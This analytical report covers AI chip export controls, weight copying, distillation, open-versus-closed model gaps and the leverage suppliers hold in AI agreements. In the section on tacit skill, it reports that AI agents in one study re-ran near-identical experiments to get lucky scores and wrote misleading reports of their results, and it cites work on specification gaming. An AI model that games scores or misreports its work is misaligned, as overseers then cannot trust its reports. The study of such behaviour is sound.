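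Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that American companies should compete in China to hold back their Chinese rivals. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia chips keep writing for CUDA and do not spend that money on Huawei's. Market shares partly support his argument. Nvidia supplied 55 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, down from the 95 percent it claimed to have had before the restrictions, and Chinese companies supplied 41 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. But Beijing's cool response to the H200 suggests that China will not let itself become dependent again, whatever the United States offers.

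Selling China more chips would also do little to hurt Huawei at the moment. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI-chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its production, so losing some orders would hardly reduce its output. The argument for selling will become stronger when the Chinese memory maker CXMT can make enough HBM and Huawei has to compete for buyers.

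Patel and colleagues prefer a middle course in which Chinese developers rent American chips outside China. American companies earn the profits, and the United States can see what the developers are doing and cut off their access. If relations break down, a data-centre operator can close a rented account the same day, whereas an exported chip keeps running. However, a customer can copy a finished model home before the account closes. The November rule requires a licence for large rentals but does not forbid them. If Washington refuses nearly every application, Chinese developers will have to rely on Huawei and smugglers, whereas if it grants many, they will keep training on machines that Washington can order switched off.

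## AI models: what can be copied and what stays scarce

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Take a model with a trillion parameters that occupy one byte each. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, copying it takes:

**10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours**

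An AI model's owner can copy it for almost nothing, and so can anyone else who gets the file. Engines and machine tools cannot spread this way, because their makers have to cast, grind and test the parts again for every customer.

Many developers therefore keep the file on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Customers of such a hosted service send questions and receive answers without holding the weights. A thief could still copy the file, but if the servers sent out no more than 1 megabit a second, the same trillion parameters would take 93 days to copy, giving the owner more time to notice. Other developers publish their weights. They lose control of an open-weight model once someone downloads it, and users can even remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

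### Methods and the people who know them

Researchers can read a published method the day it appears, but they usually need months to get it working. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, some of them using several times less computing power. Both groups had limited information about the original model, but they knew it could be built.

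Published methods also help the leading companies, possibly more than anyone else. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from methods that save a larger share of computing in larger training runs. A company with ten times the chips may therefore benefit more from the same published method.

Developers keep many other methods secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. The figures record only results, so companies presumably guard the methods behind them more closely.

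Unpublished methods spread through conversations, hiring and guesswork from public hints. Even a rival that learned everything on the day of a release would have to train a new model, which Epoch AI assumes might take three months. Real rivals learn more slowly. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed the need for their own trial and error.

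Hiring probably helps the leading AI companies at least as much as it helps those trying to catch up. Some engineers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, but many others leave universities for the richest companies. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at China's DeepSeek, and the American salary is still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

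### Data and distillation

Developers can collect much of their training text from the public internet. Open-weight developers do not seem to be running short of data, since their ratio of training data to model size has grown about threefold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They may find it harder to build the practice tasks needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

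A hosted service also gives away data of another kind. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a strong model and trains its own model on them. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, most of the ability survived a modest reduction in size but much less survived a large one:

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
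|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from Claude, whereas distilling R1 takes about 4 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere.

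Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to the blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5 but gave the public no proof, and the company replied that 37 days was too short to train such a model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that distillation mainly shortens the final step from a strong base model to one near the frontier. Thirty-seven days might be enough for that step, even if it is too short to train the whole model.

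To limit distillation, a supplier can close suspicious accounts, limit each customer's queries, or keep its best model for its own use. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. Withholding the model would work better, but the supplier would give up the revenue from selling access to it.

### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, slightly wider than in October 2025, when it was three months and about 7 points.

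Other measurements give longer gaps. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open models 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, and in August a British government institute had found a gap of 4 to 7 months. Both estimates cover only cybersecurity, so they do not show that the overall gap has grown since May. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

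The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in months or in points. A four-month lag means that a closed model reached the open model's present score four months earlier. The best closed score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) shows the same difference between the two measures on another index. In June the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. When the leading models improve in jumps, a follower can be only a few months behind and still score much lower.

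### The falling cost of running and training models

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a science exam at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

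The fall is fastest when a capability is new. The cost drops by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent two years later:

**1 ÷ 0.34⁴ ≈ 75-fold a year at first, and 1 ÷ 0.68⁴ ≈ 4.7-fold a year later**

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition drives the price down. Their figures cover exam questions and games, where a score is enough to judge the result. An office that has to check an AI's work before using it saves less, because the cost of checking does not fall as fast as the price of the AI.

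These are the costs of running an existing model. The cost of training, which matters to a rival that wants to build its own, is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that the computing needed to train a model of fixed capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of around three- to fourfold a year, including one from *The Price of Progress* (2025), but questions them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at the models that had reached each capability level with the least computing, and found a yearly fall of 16- to 60-fold.

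To compare these estimates, consider a follower that has a tenth of the leader's computing and has to wait until training becomes ten times more efficient:

**years to catch up = ln(10) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)**

The wait is 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, 10 months at 16-fold and 7 months at 60-fold. Of these rates, 60-fold best fits one real pair of models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the uncertainty in the two scores is larger than the difference between them. But followers can be expected to improve faster than the industry average, because they can copy the leader's methods and train on its model's answers.

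### A lead that lasts and a capability that does not

If the best closed models always stayed four months ahead of open ones, their developers would keep the lead, but each capability would be exclusive to them for only four months. It would then be available to anyone with a data centre, and soon afterwards to people with much less computing power. The best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

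A buyer cut off from closed models can switch to open ones, so it loses only the difference in value between the best closed model and the best open one. If a country gained 10 billion dollars a month from closed models and could gain 9 billion from open ones, it would lose 1 billion a month. It would also never run out of the substitute, because a downloaded model does not wear out.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, objects that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, since the leaders' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability. In the exam example above, OpenAI made both models. These falling prices are a good reason to expect the leaders to keep their customers, but they give the leaders less leverage, because a customer the leaders refused could still buy the same capability elsewhere at a higher price.

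A lead of a few months matters most where people compete directly. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A government with early access to a stronger model could find and repair such flaws before its opponents had the same tool. Early access is therefore worth something in a negotiation, but only if it includes each new model.

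### Is training a large model like making a jet engine?

Large training runs require skill that money cannot buy immediately. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum commenter calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips is another example.

OpenAI's published figures show a sudden improvement afterwards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since early 2026 the company's models have been improving about seven times faster than in previous years at predicting its own code. gw thinks OpenAI fixed the problems it had with large training runs, then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, even a leader with plenty of money and talent can take two years to learn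 what it needs, and the recent pace may not last.

However, several AI developers matched a rival's reasoning models within months, and no engine maker has matched a rival's new design that quickly. One likely reason is that AI engineers find out quickly whether a training run is going well. They can measure how well the model predicts text during training, and Kaplan says this measure can forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. Outside estimates usually put the length of the largest runs at three to four months, while a flaw in a turbine blade may take years of service to appear.

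Computing power is much harder for a follower to obtain than skill. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. In Teece's terms, computing power is the scarce complementary asset needed to profit from methods that, like the scanner, are easily copied.

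AI could also make skill more of an advantage, because the leaders can run more copies of better models to speed up their research. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, cites self-reported estimates that AI makes researchers about two to four times as productive, but stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain. If the gains are real and grow, the gap between leaders and followers could widen even if the followers' share of computing stays the same.

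### AI and tacit skill in other industries

AI has already weakened one barrier to copying software, the slow expert work of reverse engineering it. In October 2026, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the task suits AI because a computer can automatically check each attempt against the original. An AI agent can therefore make thousands of wrong attempts in a day and find out immediately that each one is wrong.

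The same condition holds for some small research tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a simple image classifier as fast as possible, with each solution scored over 200 runs. Earlier models mostly shortened the existing training schedule, but Claude Fable made more substantial changes.

Longer research projects are harder to automate. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each agent had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and no knowledge of the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, and both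 wrote misleading reports of their results.

Newer models still could not fully reproduce the result, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got furthest by partly rebuilding the published method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up. The laser builders Collins studied also had a description and could not fully reproduce the result it described. The study covers only one method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year ago, so the study is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

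Physical products add waiting time that faster thinking cannot remove:

**development time with AI = desk work ÷ speed-up + physical tests**

Suppose a new engine part takes 6 months of desk work and 18 months of casting, running and inspection. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to 18.6. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to eliminate half the tests, the total falls to 9.6. A foundry would therefore gain more from an AI that identified which variable had spoiled a blade than from one that designed blades faster. But such an AI would need measurements that the leading foundries keep to themselves.

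This suggests the software parts of the older chokepoints will weaken first. Huawei's programming tools for AI chips and Chinese controllers for machine tools are largely software, and their makers can test many changes in minutes. Suppliers of blades that have to survive thousands of flights should keep their leverage longest. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that physical research will have advanced proportionally less than digital work by the end of the decade.

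### What suppliers could offer in an AI agreement

An international agreement might ask countries to limit the AI they develop and promise them something in return, such as chips, hosted access, regular updates or technical support. These differ in how much the recipient keeps if the supplier later stops providing them.

Chips keep running after a dispute, so a supplier can withhold only future deliveries. Losing those deliveries still matters because the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. At that rate, a country with 5 percent of the total when deliveries stopped would have 1.9 percent after a year and 0.7 percent after two. Chips are also the hardest of the four to replace, as long as China's factories remain so far behind.

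Suppliers can easily attach conditions to hosted access, as they can to rented chips, because they can monitor it and end it at once. A recipient that lost access would fall back on open models and be set back a few months. But a country without its own data centres would need someone else's chips to run those models. A promise of access to a large amount of computing would therefore be more valuable than a promise of access to a particular model.

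Some governments will not want to send their questions to foreign servers. A supplier could instead install a model in the country's own data centre and replace it every few months, though it would have to trust the government not to leak the weights. If the supplier stopped the updates, the government would still have the last version. A freely available model would match that version after about four months, if open models still trailed the best ones by as much as they do now. From then on, the supplier would be withholding only the difference between its newest model and the best open one.

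Support includes engineers who keep a data centre running, repair security flaws and help local developers. It would be most valuable to countries with few experienced staff, but its value would fall each year as those staff learned the work, and the supplier could not take back what it had taught them.

American suppliers cannot promise exclusive access to anything that Chinese developers soon publish. In the older technologies, unity among suppliers was the best predictor of lasting leverage, and model suppliers are not united. That could change if developers stopped publishing. Models already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind each month, and hosted access to the newest closed models would give suppliers much more leverage. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases, and that Meta prepared a closed model before promising to open later versions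 eventually. China also has some leverage, because it could offer to keep its companies' best models open or threaten to close them.
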